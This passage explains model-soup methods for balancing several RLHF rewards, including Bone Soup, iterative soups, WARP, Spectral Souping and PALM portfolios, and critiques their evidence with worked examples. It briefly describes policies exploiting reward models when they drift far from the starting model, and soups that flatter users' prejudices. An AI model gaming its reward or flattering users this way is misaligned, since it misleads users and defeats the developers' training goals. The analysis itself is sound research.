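An ordinary soup follows the straight line between the two experts and misses the Pareto front, the curve of best policies. Bone Soup's line passes through two points nearer the middle of the front, so it stays close to the front there. Rame and colleagues had already found that one MORL-trained ingredient improved their captioning front, and Bone Soup trains every ingredient with MORL.

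The example is a little unfair to ordinary soups because it sets λ = μ. The best soup of the two original experts gives the second a 71% share and falls 0.26 short of the best policy, while the equal soup falls 0.90 short. So about 70% of the equal soup's shortfall comes from the mixing weights, and the rest from the experts.

### Choosing the backbone rewards

With N rewards, Bone Soup trains N backbones. Backbone i gives reward i weight β and each other reward weight (1 − β)/(N − 1). With three rewards and β = 0.6, the first backbone trains on 0.6R₁ + 0.2R₂ + 0.2R₃. Setting β = 1 gives ordinary rewarded soups. If β is close to 1/N, the backbones are nearly identical and mixing them changes very little.

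To choose β, Xie and colleagues trained a set of backbones with each of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for 20% of the full number of steps, then kept the value with the highest hypervolume. For N rewards, these trials add up to 0.6N full runs. With two rewards, the whole procedure takes 3.2 full runs, or 2.8 if the winning pair continues from its trial, while rewarded soups need two. The search is also reliable only if the best β after 20% of training is still the best at the end, which seems uncertain because experts drift further apart as training goes on.

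### Turning preference weights into mixing weights

A backbone no longer stands for one reward, so the developer has to convert a user's preference weights μ into mixing weights λ. For two rewards, put each backbone's reward weights into a column of a matrix:

B = [ β, 1 − β ; 1 − β, β ]

A soup with mixing weights λ then corresponds to the reward weights Bλ. Setting Bλ = μ and solving gives λ = B⁻¹μ, which works out as

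λ₁ = (μ₁ − (1 − β)) / (2β − 1)

λ₂ = (μ₂ − (1 − β)) / (2β − 1)

With β = 0.8, a user who weights helpfulness at 0.7 and harmlessness at 0.3 gets mixing weights of 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 and 0.1/0.6 = 0.17. These recover the user's helpfulness weight, since 0.83 × 0.8 + 0.17 × 0.2 = 0.7. Setting λ = μ instead would produce a soup that corresponds to a helpfulness weight of 0.62. Xie and colleagues tested this shortcut on question answering. It did worse than ordinary soups on one pair of rewards, slightly better on two, and worse than the full method on all three.

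With more rewards, the developer subtracts (1 − β)/(N − 1) from each preference weight and divides the result by β − (1 − β)/(N − 1).

Strong user preferences are a problem because they make one of the mixing weights negative. A user who cares only about helpfulness gets weights of 1.33 and −0.33 at β = 0.8, and 3 and −2 at β = 0.6. This happens whenever a preference weight falls outside the range from 1 − β to β. At β = 0.6, that affects eight of the eleven settings on a grid with steps of 0.1. Shi and colleagues found that a soup with weights of 3 and −2 only repeated a single word. Each of their experts was trained on one reward, and two backbones lie much closer together than those experts, so the same weights should move the model less far. But extrapolation also magnifies chance differences between the two training runs. If those differences are independent, weights of 3 and −2 multiply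 their typical size by 3.6, while an equal average multiplies it by 0.7.

The conversion also assumes that the best parameters change linearly with the reward weights. In the parabola model, this holds when the rewards have equal curvature, in which case ordinary soups are already optimal. For Xie and colleagues' example, the formulas give the following losses compared with the best policy for each user.

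| Weight on R₁ | Ordinary soup, λ = μ | Ordinary soup, best λ | Bone Soup, β = 0.6 | Bone Soup, β = 0.8 | Two experts plus one MORL run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0 |

Bone Soup does far better for balanced users and worse for users at the extremes. The method in the last column keeps the two original experts, adds a policy trained at equal weights, and interpolates between neighbours. It needs three full training runs, about the same as Bone Soup with its search, and has the lowest average loss in the table. Real networks don't behave exactly like parabolas, so these results don't settle which method is better, but a developer considering Bone Soup should probably try this simpler method too.

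Bone Soup has one more step after merging. It pushes the merged model further from the starting model:

θ_final = θ_merged + α·(θ_merged − θ_start)

Xie and colleagues pick α from 0.1 to 0.5 on validation data. With α = 0.3, a parameter that moved by +0.027 after averaging in the earlier recipe would move by +0.035. This extrapolation partly reverses the dilution that averaging causes, but increases the KL divergence. Xie and colleagues ran the baselines with the settings from the original papers, which don't include extrapolation, so some of the gain over ordinary soups may come from the extrapolation and not from the backbones.

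### Results for Bone Soup

The team used T5-large for long-form question answering, with rewards for factuality, relevance and completeness. It used Llama-2 7B for the assistant task and for Reddit summaries. The table gives hypervolumes, where higher is better. For question answering, the Bone Soup column shows the range over the three values of β.

| Rewards | Rewarded soups | Output mixing | Rewards-in-Context | Bone Soup |
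|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless | 1.06 | 1.08 | 0.45 | 1.24 |
| Helpful, humorous | 1.12 | 1.09 | 0.66 | 1.24 |
| Faithful, preferred summary | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.23 | 1.12 |
| Factual, relevant | 0.28 | – | – | 0.33–0.35 |
| Complete, relevant | 0.82 | – | – | 0.83–0.89 |
| Factual, complete | 0.17 | – | – | 0.19–0.21 |

Bone Soup beat ordinary soups on every pair, by 11% and 17% on the assistant task and by 84% on summaries. No single β was best for all three question-answering pairs, but all three values beat ordinary soups on each pair, so a developer who picks a slightly wrong β still gains something. The large gain on summaries fits Lee and colleagues' finding that ordinary soups do badly on that task. Rewards-in-Context had a higher hypervolume than Bone Soup on summaries, but its front had only six points, compared with Bone Soup's eleven, and its rewards followed the preference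 weights less reliably.

The comparison with MORL is harder to interpret because its reported hypervolumes are too low. Xie and colleagues list 0.27, 0.61 and 0.16 for MORL on question answering, below even the ordinary soups, but those fronts contain only two or three points each. In the plotted fronts, which are a better guide, Bone Soup came close to MORL on all three reward pairs and passed it on two. In a test with all three rewards, MORL's front dominated the ordinary soups' front, and Bone Soup's dominated MORL's.

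Almost all of these scores came from reward models. A GPT judge also preferred Bone Soup to ordinary soups on factuality and relevance, but Xie and colleagues list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation. They also didn't test more than three rewards.

### Merging during training

Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, keep one reward per expert but don't let the experts train alone for long. Iterative Rewarded Soups works as follows:

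1. Make one copy of the starting model for each reward.
2. Train each copy on its own reward for m steps.
3. Average the copies' parameters, usually with λ = μ.
4. Replace every copy with the average and go back to step 2, until each copy has trained for T steps in total.

If m = T, there is a single merge at the end, which is an ordinary soup. If m = 1, the method becomes joint training. Every expert takes one step from the same point, and the average of those steps is a single step along the weighted average of the gradients, which is what MORL would take. (This is exact for plain gradient descent. The Adam optimiser, which Ghari and colleagues used, rescales each expert's gradient separately, so the match is only approximate.)

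The parameter y from the Bone Soup example shows what happens in between. Suppose the learning rate is such that each step on R₁ closes 10% of the distance to its peak, each step on R₂ closes 40%, and the loop repeats until y settles. The best value of y for equal preferences is −0.6.

| Steps between merges (m) | Where y settles | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.54 | 0.01 |
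| 4 | −0.43 | 0.07 |
| 10 | −0.21 | 0.38 |
| 20 | −0.06 | 0.72 |
| no merge until the end | 0 | 0.90 |

If merges are far apart, both experts reach their peaks, and the average weights the peaks equally even though R₂ is much more sensitive to y. If merges are frequent, the expert for R₂ moves much further between them, so the average correctly shifts towards R₂'s peak.

Joint training is always best in this example, so the case for an intermediate value of m must depend on an effect that the parabolas don't capture. Ghari and colleagues argue that a model trained on a combined reward may fail to learn skills specific to one objective, particularly when most of the objectives are similar and a minority conflicts with them. But experts trained entirely separately may differ too much to merge well. Both claims are plausible but need experimental support.

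### What the convergence result proves

Ghari and colleagues prove a bound on how far the merged model's loss can be from the best possible loss for the user's preferences. They assume that every loss is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl, with curvature between a minimum c and a maximum L), that no gradient is longer than G, and that the learning rate shrinks over time. With equal preference weights and every expert training in every round, the bound is

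gap ≤ [ 4L·(3LΔ + 4(m − 1)²G²)/c² + γLD²/2 ] / (γ + T)

Here D is the distance from the starting model to the best one, and γ is one less than the larger of 8L/c and m. Δ measures conflict between the rewards as the best joint loss minus the average of the best losses the experts could reach separately.

For any fixed m, the bound falls to zero as training gets longer. A better starting model and more similar rewards also tighten it. But an ordinary soup has m = T, so the term (m − 1)² outgrows the denominator and the bound gets worse with more training. This agrees with the table, where experts that merge only at the end converge to the wrong point.

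Ghari and colleagues' bound is always lowest at m = 1, which is joint training, so it doesn't support their suggestion that a moderate m may give the best result. A larger m can help only by increasing γ in the denominator, which reduces the effect of Δ. Under the stated assumptions, Δ can't exceed G²/2c, which is too small to offset the growth of (m − 1)². The assumptions are also restrictive. Neural networks don't have convex losses, as Ghari and colleagues acknowledge, and a strongly convex loss can have bounded gradients only within a limited region.

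Chen and colleagues make a similar argument in *MapReduce LoRA*, which also repeatedly trains and merges experts. In their model of each round, every expert maximises its reward minus a penalty on its squared distance from the last merged model. They conclude, without assuming convexity, that repeated rounds reach the joint optimum. That is too strong. The Bone Soup example meets their conditions, but at the largest step size they allow, y settles at −0.43 instead of −0.6. Repeated merging still gets much closer to the joint optimum than a soup of fully trained experts does.

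### Molecules, DNA and summaries

Ghari and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, each with three equally weighted rewards. In the first, a small GPT-2 model wrote molecules in a text notation, aiming for high polarizability, a moderate gap between two electron energy levels, and low internal energy. In the second, another GPT-2 model wrote DNA sequences of 200 base pairs meant to be active in three human cell lines. In the third, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote Reddit summaries of up to 32 tokens.

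The experts merged every 4 steps on molecules (out of 100 in total), every 8 on DNA (out of 200), and every 40 on summaries (out of 160). The table gives average rewards, and the average for summaries includes ROUGE. RLOO, in the third row, is a reinforcement learning algorithm that, unlike PPO, doesn't need a value model.

| Task | MORL | Rewarded soups | Rewards-in-Context | Iterative soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
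| Molecules | 1.291 | 1.306 | 0.677 | 1.402 |
| DNA, trained with PPO | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.584 | 0.593 |
| DNA, trained with RLOO | 0.579 | 0.581 | – | 0.583 |
| Summaries | 0.453 | 0.473 | 0.452 | 0.485 |

Iterative soups had the highest average in every row, but their lead over ordinary soups ranged from 7% on molecules to almost nothing on DNA with RLOO. Ghari and colleagues report no repeated runs. For statistical significance, they offer a consistency score, but it measures how the rewards of a single output compare with one another, not how much results vary between runs. On DNA, changing the training algorithm shrank the lead from 0.026 to 0.001, so differences of this size may well depend on training details.

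Results were mixed on the consistency score, which divides an output's average reward by the spread among its three rewards. Iterative soups were partly meant to reduce unevenness across objectives, yet on molecules they had the lowest score of the four methods, at 3.6 against 4.3 for ordinary soups. With RLOO, they also scored well below ordinary soups, at 4.0 against 5.7. Iterative soups did best on summaries.

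For molecules and DNA, the averages cover only the outputs that no other output from the same model dominates. This suits drug design, where a chemist wants a few excellent candidates, but it makes the averages a poor measure of a typical output. Each method also produced one model for one set of preferences, so the tests don't measure a front of trade-offs in the sense used elsewhere for soups and MORL.

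The MORL baseline was at a disadvantage. Each reinforcement learning run had the same number of steps, but soups and iterative soups trained three experts, so they used about three times as many generated outputs as MORL. For summaries, both kinds of soup also used mixing weights selected from seven sets by reward score. Ghari and colleagues note that their MORL implementation differs from the weighted-sum formula in their paper, so it isn't exactly the m = 1 case.

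Better merging can replace part of the gain from better training. On molecules, Ghari and colleagues also combined the experts with MolMoE, a more elaborate merging method designed for molecules. It raised ordinary soups from 1.306 to 1.340 and left iterative soups at 1.400, so the lead of iterative soups fell from 0.096 to 0.060. On DNA, searching for the best mixing weights at each merge didn't help, scoring 0.579 against 0.583 for equal weights.

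### What each method gives up

| | Rewarded soups | Bone Soup | Iterative soups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for N rewards | N runs | N runs, plus up to 0.6N for the search | N runs for each set of preferences |
| Can experts train separately? | yes | yes, but each needs every reward model | no, they merge every m steps |
| A new user preference needs | new mixing weights | new mixing weights, sometimes negative | usually a new round of training |
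| A new reward needs | one run | N + 1 new runs to follow the recipe | more training for all the experts |

Bone Soup still lets the developer serve a new preference without any training, which is the most useful property of soups. The developer can also train the backbones on different machines, but two organisations can no longer train their experts without sharing reward models.

Adding a reward is the larger burden because the recipe trains every backbone on a mix of all the rewards. A developer could avoid retraining the old backbones by training just one new one, for example on 0.1R₁ + 0.1R₂ + 0.8R₃. The matrix would still be invertible, so the conversion to mixing weights would still work. But the old backbones would not have been trained on the new reward, which is the problem Bone Soup was meant to solve.

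Iterative soups give up more of the ability to choose a trade-off after training. Each merge uses the preference weights, so Ghari and colleagues assume that the developer knows them before training. On the molecule task, the experts train separately for only four steps after the last merge, so mixing them in other proportions would give nearly the same model. Serving eleven preferences over two rewards would therefore take 22 training runs, compared with 11 for MORL and two for ordinary soups. Unless the developer needs only one trade-off, this removes the main reason for using soups. A longer final stretch of separate training would restore some of the range but lose some of the quality.

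For a single fixed trade-off, iterative soups should be compared with MORL rather than ordinary soups, and there is little evidence that they beat a MORL policy trained with the same compute. A developer who wants a range of trade-offs from one training process can also use preference-conditioned policies, such as MAESTRO, which need less compute than two experts.

### Evidence from other groups

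No outside team seems to have published a rerun of either paper's experiments. Xie and colleagues use Bone Soup as the first stage of *Merge and Guide* and include a table of question-answering results, but the hypervolumes are identical to those in *Bone Soups*, and the two papers appear to share a first author. Kong and colleagues work independently, but their *Evolutionary Soups* still trains each expert on one reward and focuses on learning how to merge the experts, so it doesn't test backbone rewards.

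Iterative merging has better support, because Chen and colleagues arrived at nearly the same loop in the same month, using different models and a different training algorithm. On images, merging four times gave them better results than merging once. They also ran a language test on Llama-2 7B with three rounds of merging, using the same data and training settings as Bone Soup's assistant task. They report gains of 43% in helpfulness and 137% in harmlessness, though such percentages mean little for reward scores. Their tests support repeated merging, though they were also testing their own method, and the results don't confirm the particular gains that Ghari and colleagues report.

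## Who chooses the mixing weights: developers and individual users

Ordinary soups let the mixing weights be chosen after training, whereas iterative soups need the preference weights before training starts. In published recipes for commercial models, the developer chooses one merge and releases it. Researchers working on personalization try to let each user choose the weights, or to have software choose them by estimating what the user wants.

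### Merging policies trained on the same reward

A developer with a single reward still faces a trade-off between reward and drift, because a policy that drifts far from its starting model may exploit the reward model or lose abilities from pretraining. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) manages this trade-off by merging policies trained on the same reward. Ramé also led the 2023 work on rewarded soups, which merges policies trained on separate rewards.

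The first change is to the KL penalty. Ordinary RLHF measures drift from the fixed supervised model, while WARP measures it from a running average of the policy, which moves 1% of the way towards the current policy at every step. The penalty is therefore strict early in training and loosens later. The team tested this on Gemma 7B, an open Google model. With the fixed model as the reference and a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the reward stopped rising at about −0.62, and lowering β to 0.01 only raised this to −0.46. Without any penalty, the reward rose quickly, but the KL divergence reached 200 within about 1,000 steps, which the team took as a sign that the policy was exploiting the reward model. Using the running average gave the best reward for a given amount of drift.

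The developer then trains several policies separately, changing only the order of the prompts, and merges them. Ramé and colleagues found that the changes made by separate runs are almost at right angles to each other. This explains much of the dilution seen in ordinary soups. The average of two perpendicular changes of equal length is only 71% as long as either, and the average of four is half as long. WARP keeps the length by using spherical interpolation:

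θ = θ₀ + [ sin((1−λ)Ω)·δ₁ + sin(λΩ)·δ₂ ] / sin Ω

Here θ₀ is the starting model, δ₁ and δ₂ are the changes made by the two runs, and Ω is the angle between them. At λ = 0.5 and Ω = 90°, spherical interpolation gives each change a coefficient of 0.71, compared with 0.5 in plain averaging. It consistently gave higher rewards than plain averaging, with slightly more drift. These runs used the same reward, so a right angle between two experts is poor evidence that their rewards conflict.

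Finally, the developer interpolates between the merged model and the starting model:

θ = (1 − t)·θ₀ + t·θ_merged

The developer chooses the share t. Lowering it from 1 reduces the KL divergence proportionally more than the reward, probably because for small changes the divergence grows with the square of the distance, so halving the distance cuts the divergence to about a quarter. Every value of t tested gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than the policies had during training, and merging up to five policies improved it further.

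The procedure can then repeat from the model at t = 0.3. The team compared answers side by side with those of Mixtral 8x7B, a larger open model, on a scale where 0.5 means "slightly better". The average score was 0.07 for a single run with the moving anchor, 0.13 after one round of merging and 0.18 after three. Two more rounds didn't improve it. These gains are small, and three rounds, with two policies per round, took 46,000 training steps, compared with 9,000 for the single run. The final model also scored 66.8% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, against 55.6% for Google's released Gemma 7B 1.1. Google used a different training recipe for that release, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of merging.

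### Merges in released models

Google used a version of this approach in its next open models. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024) describes supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF, with a reward model about ten times larger than the policy. The team averaged the models from each phase, and also averaged models from runs of the whole pipeline with different hyperparameters, citing *WARP*. The paper's post-training section gives no mixing weights, and its ablations test distillation and architecture but not the effect of merging.

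*Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its model of that name, gives more detail about a coding expert. At each of two supervised stages, Cohere trained several copies with different random seeds and averaged the best two or three. Cohere found that reinforcement learning was more stable and gave better results when it started from a merged checkpoint rather than a single fine-tuned expert. Cohere then merged the trained model with the checkpoint that training had started from, again following *WARP*.

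For Command A's multilingual expert, averaging the weights of models trained with different seeds gave a slight improvement after supervised training and none after preference tuning. That conflicts with the clear gains in *WARP*, although the two teams used different training algorithms. Both company reports are more than a year old, so they may not describe current practice.

Most of these merges combine runs that share a goal, so changing the proportions would give a user little new. To offer users a meaningful choice, a company would need models fine-tuned for different goals, and it would have to host them and test the mixtures users could select. Three rewards with weights in steps of 0.1 would give 66 mixtures. The Gemma Team instead chose one recipe to improve helpfulness while limiting safety problems and hallucinations, so they could test one finished model and everyone received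 the same compromise.

### Equal preferences and unequal mixing weights

Suppose a company lets users set the mixing weights, and a user asks for equal weight on helpfulness and conciseness. Setting the interpolation weights λ equal to the user's preference weights μ averages the two fine-tuned models equally, which may not be what the user meant if the two reward models score on different scales.

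For example, suppose helpfulness scores run from 0 to 10, conciseness scores run from 0 to 1, and the two rewards otherwise have the same shape. In the parabola model, the soup with the highest equally weighted sum of raw scores is then 91% helpful expert and 9% concise expert, though someone who cares about both equally would expect a more even mix. If the developer first rescales both rewards to run from 0 to 1, the best soup is half and half.

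The KL penalty can push the answer the other way. Multiplying a reward by ten has the same effect on training as dividing the penalty's weight, β, by ten, so the helpful expert moves further from the starting model. Suppose the experts change different parameters, the penalty grows with the square of the distance, and it is as strong as the conciseness reward. The concise expert then stops halfway to its reward's peak, while the helpful expert gets 91% of the way. An equal soup covers 25% of the distance to the first peak and 45% to the second. To make equal progress on both goals, the developer would need about 65% of the concise expert and 35% of the helpful one.

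Developers can avoid much of this by rescaling the rewards before training. They can also measure the soups directly, as Rame and colleagues did in their 2023 search on held-out prompts. For three experts, scoring all 66 soups on 500 prompts would take 33,000 generated answers. That is about as many as LambdaMix needed for all of its training, but scoring doesn't require updating any parameters.

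The developer has to score the 66 soups on each reward only once. The best soup for any user can then be found by computing 66 weighted sums of the average scores. Choosing the highest of 66 noisy averages favours soups that happened to score well on those prompts, so the final check needs new prompts. Bone Soup replaces the search with a formula that assumes the best parameters change linearly with the reward weights. With either method, the user still has to supply the preference weights, and few people could say whether they want a weight of 0.6 or 0.7 on helpfulness.

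### Learning the mixing weights from a user's choices

In *Spectral Souping*, Chow and colleagues estimate the mixing weights from a user's choices between pairs of answers. They start by training one expert per preference. For any answer, they then compute the reward R_k that expert k's training implies, which is β times the logarithm of the answer's probability under the expert divided by its probability under the starting model. It is high when training on preference k made the answer much more likely. If the user prefers answer y⁺ to answer y⁻, the method adjusts λ to reduce

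−log σ( Σ_k λ_k·[R_k(y⁺) − R_k(y⁻)] )

This is the loss used to train reward models, except that the experts are fixed and only the mixing weights are learned. The loss is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

Suppose the helpful expert scores the chosen answer 2 points higher than the rejected one, and the concise expert scores it 1 point lower. With mixing weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the formula predicts that the user would pick the chosen answer 62% of the time. With 0.8 and 0.2, it predicts 80%, so this choice is evidence for giving the helpful expert more weight. The mixing weights don't have to sum to one here, and some can be negative.

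Despite the name, the main version mixes the experts' logits instead of averaging their parameters, and any remaining weight goes to the starting model. A second version, which samples tokens from the starting model and accepts or rejects them according to the experts, did about as well. Chow and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 3 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using five simulated users per task. They compared it with RLHF policies trained separately for each user, which they treated as a practical upper limit.

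| Task | Experts | Performance relative to a policy trained for the user | Number of experts below which performance fell sharply |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 30 | 83% | 7 |
| Writing prompts for an image generator | 32 | 88% | 5 |
| Sleep coaching | 15 | 72% | 13 |

The method also beat Personalized Soups, even after the team had tuned the mixing weights for Personalized Soups. Since both methods then had tuned weights, the advantage probably comes mostly from mixing outputs. But mixing outputs takes more computation, and even the smallest workable sets in the table would need 5 to 13 forward passes per token, while a soup needs one.

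The simulated users were reward models, a pretrained utility function, and a language model that scored conversations against a rubric. Their preferences were fixed, so the results don't show how well the method would follow a person who is tired, inconsistent or still working out what they want. The team's theory also doesn't explain why learning λ helps. Its bound on lost reward includes a penalty for mismatch between the preference weights and the relative sizes of the mixing weights, so departures from λ = μ count as a possible loss.

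### Predicting the weights from the prompt

The right balance may depend on the question as well as the person, since a medical question calls for accuracy and a limerick calls for humour. *Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to predict the preference weights from the prompt, so that nobody has to enter them.

The training targets come from existing human comparisons. For each prompt, the team uses every reward model to score the answer that people preferred, then converts the scores to weights with a softmax, which makes them positive and sum to one. If the preferred answer scores 2 for accuracy and 1 for humour, the targets are 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1.

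This assumes that a high score on a quality means people wanted that quality, but the answer they rejected might have scored just as high. A polite answer to a harmless question will score well on harmlessness even if nobody was thinking about harm. Differences in scale can also distort the weights. If accuracy scores run from 0 to 10 and humour scores from 0 to 1, an answer that scores 8 and 0.8 would have 99.9% of its weight on accuracy unless the developer rescales the scores first.

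Liu and colleagues used the predicted weights to train MORL policies and policies that read the weights from the prompt, but not to mix a soup. In the MORL test, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on four rewards and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. The policy trained with predicted weights had a win rate of 63.5% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, compared with 44.2% for a policy trained with equal fixed weights.

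The fixed-weight policy was a weak baseline, since even simple DPO reached 49.0%. The best of the other methods reached 62.0%, so the predicted weights had a much smaller advantage over a good single-objective method. The accompanying theorem doesn't show that one approach has a smaller loss than the other, because as printed it gives only lower limits on both losses.

The comparison with rewarded soups used LLaMA-7B with equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness. The soup scored −0.11 on harmlessness and 0.93 on helpfulness, and the prompt-conditioned policy scored 0.57 and 2.10. Most of that gap doesn't come from predicting weights, because Rewards-in-Context, which samples its training preferences at random, scored 0.34 and 2.00. The MORL baseline is also doubtful, because its harmlessness and helpfulness scores are identical in the two-reward and three-reward tables, although adding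 a third reward should have changed the policy.

This kind of predictor saves users effort but gives them no extra control. Two people who ask the same question get the same weights, which depend on the comparisons and reward models the developer chose.

### How few policies can serve everyone

Developers could also offer users a few policies to choose from. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, look for the smallest set of policies, which they call a portfolio, that serves every preference nearly as well as a policy made specially for it. A policy's score is its weighted rewards minus any KL penalty, and for any preference weights, at least one policy in the portfolio must score within a chosen tolerance of the best achievable.

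Their algorithm, PALM, works as follows:

1. Lay out a grid of preference weights, with points spaced in proportion to the size of each weight, except near zero, where a fixed step prevents the grid from becoming too dense.
2. Find a preference on the grid that the existing policies may not serve well, optimise a policy for it, and repeat until none is left.
3. Remove any policy whose preferences the others already cover.

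The second step saves most of the work because it often rules out the need for a new policy before one is trained. In the earlier table, policy A scores 9 and 2, and policy B scores 6 and 6. Suppose that A is the best policy for a user who cares only about helpfulness, and B is the best for a user with equal weights. Their scores for these users are 9 and 6. A user with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 is halfway between the two users, so any policy's score for this user is the average of its scores for the other two. No policy can therefore score above (9 + 6)/2 = 7.5. Policy A already scores 7.25, which is at least 96% of the best possible score, so the search can skip training a new policy for this user.

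The table gives the largest portfolio for each task.

| Task | Rewards | Preferences on the grid | Policies optimised | Policies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths answers, brief or helpful | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

These portfolios generally lost less on the worst-served preference than sets of the same size chosen at random or at even spacing. PALM also used more compute, because the other sets required optimising only the policies they kept. For HelpSteer, the team picked four rewards with little overlap from the 19 available, and the resulting policies lost only moderately more when tested on preferences over all 19.

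The guarantee is far looser than these results. With d rewards, a relative tolerance a and an additive tolerance b, the theorem limits the portfolio to

d·(2 + (6/a)·log(1/b))^(d−1)

policies. For two rewards, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.01, that is about 560, while three or four were enough in practice.

Kim and colleagues tested their method on fine-tuned policies and output mixing but not on soups. Soups need less training, since two experts cover two rewards, while PALM took between 6 and 13 fine-tuning runs to produce its three maths policies. A developer could combine the two ideas by running the search over soups, replacing each training run with a search for the best mixing weights, and keeping perhaps five soups as presets. The tolerance would then be measured against the best soup for each preference, not the best possible policy.

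Presets also help users who don't know what a given setting will do. Kim and colleagues point out that someone who cares three times as much about helpfulness as harmlessness may not like what weights of 0.75 and 0.25 produce. In one of their tests, they asked two experts and an equal mixture of the two, "Is it wrong to kill rabbits for fun?" The equal mixture gave nearly the same answer as one of the experts, apart from a few garbled tokens. A mixture at about 0.7 and 0.3, which PALM had selected, gave an answer different from both.

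### The case for user control, and its limits

In 2023, Rame and colleagues argued for letting users choose the mixing weights. Under ordinary RLHF, engineers settle the trade-offs before training, using a reward model that reflects the tastes of a fairly small group of labellers, and users cannot see or change those decisions. Adjustable weights would make the choice more transparent and help people with minority preferences. If 80% of users want short answers and 20% want long ones, a policy trained on the average judgment will tend to write short answers for everyone, while a soup can serve both groups.

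The second argument is stronger than the first. Soups can serve different tastes with little extra compute, but only for qualities that the developer has trained an expert on. A group whose values none of the reward models measure gains nothing from being able to adjust the weights. Transparency is also limited, since seeing the weights doesn't help users much if they can't predict the effect of changing them. Software that infers the weights makes the choice even less visible, unless it lets users see and correct them.

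Rame and colleagues also concede that personalization could reinforce users' biases and increase polarization. The danger is clearest in methods that learn from users' choices. If someone usually prefers answers that confirm their political views, and one expert model produces more of those answers, their choices will increase that model's weight. The experiments on soups mostly measure how well a model satisfies a stated or simulated preference, so an answer that flatters a user's prejudices could count as a success.

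One response is personalization within bounds, a policy proposal in which the law and the provider set limits that users can't change, and users choose freely within them. For a soup, the simplest limit is a minimum mixing weight for the harmless expert. But the same weight can produce quite different behaviour depending on reward scales, KL penalties and the other experts, so the provider would have to set limits on tested behaviour instead, which is much easier if users choose from five presets than if they can pick any mix.

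A provider could also build the limit into the experts by adding the same safety reward S to each expert's own reward. The preference weights sum to one, so

μ₁(R₁ + S) + … + μ_N(R_N + S) = μ₁R₁ + … + μ_NR_N + S

and the safety reward counts in full whatever the user chooses. Users could then adjust length, tone or technical level but not safety. This holds exactly for the reward being optimised, but a soup only approximates the best policy for that reward, so the provider would still need to test the mixtures.

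Either limit works only while the provider controls the merging. Once it publishes its experts, anyone can choose the mixing weights, including negative ones.
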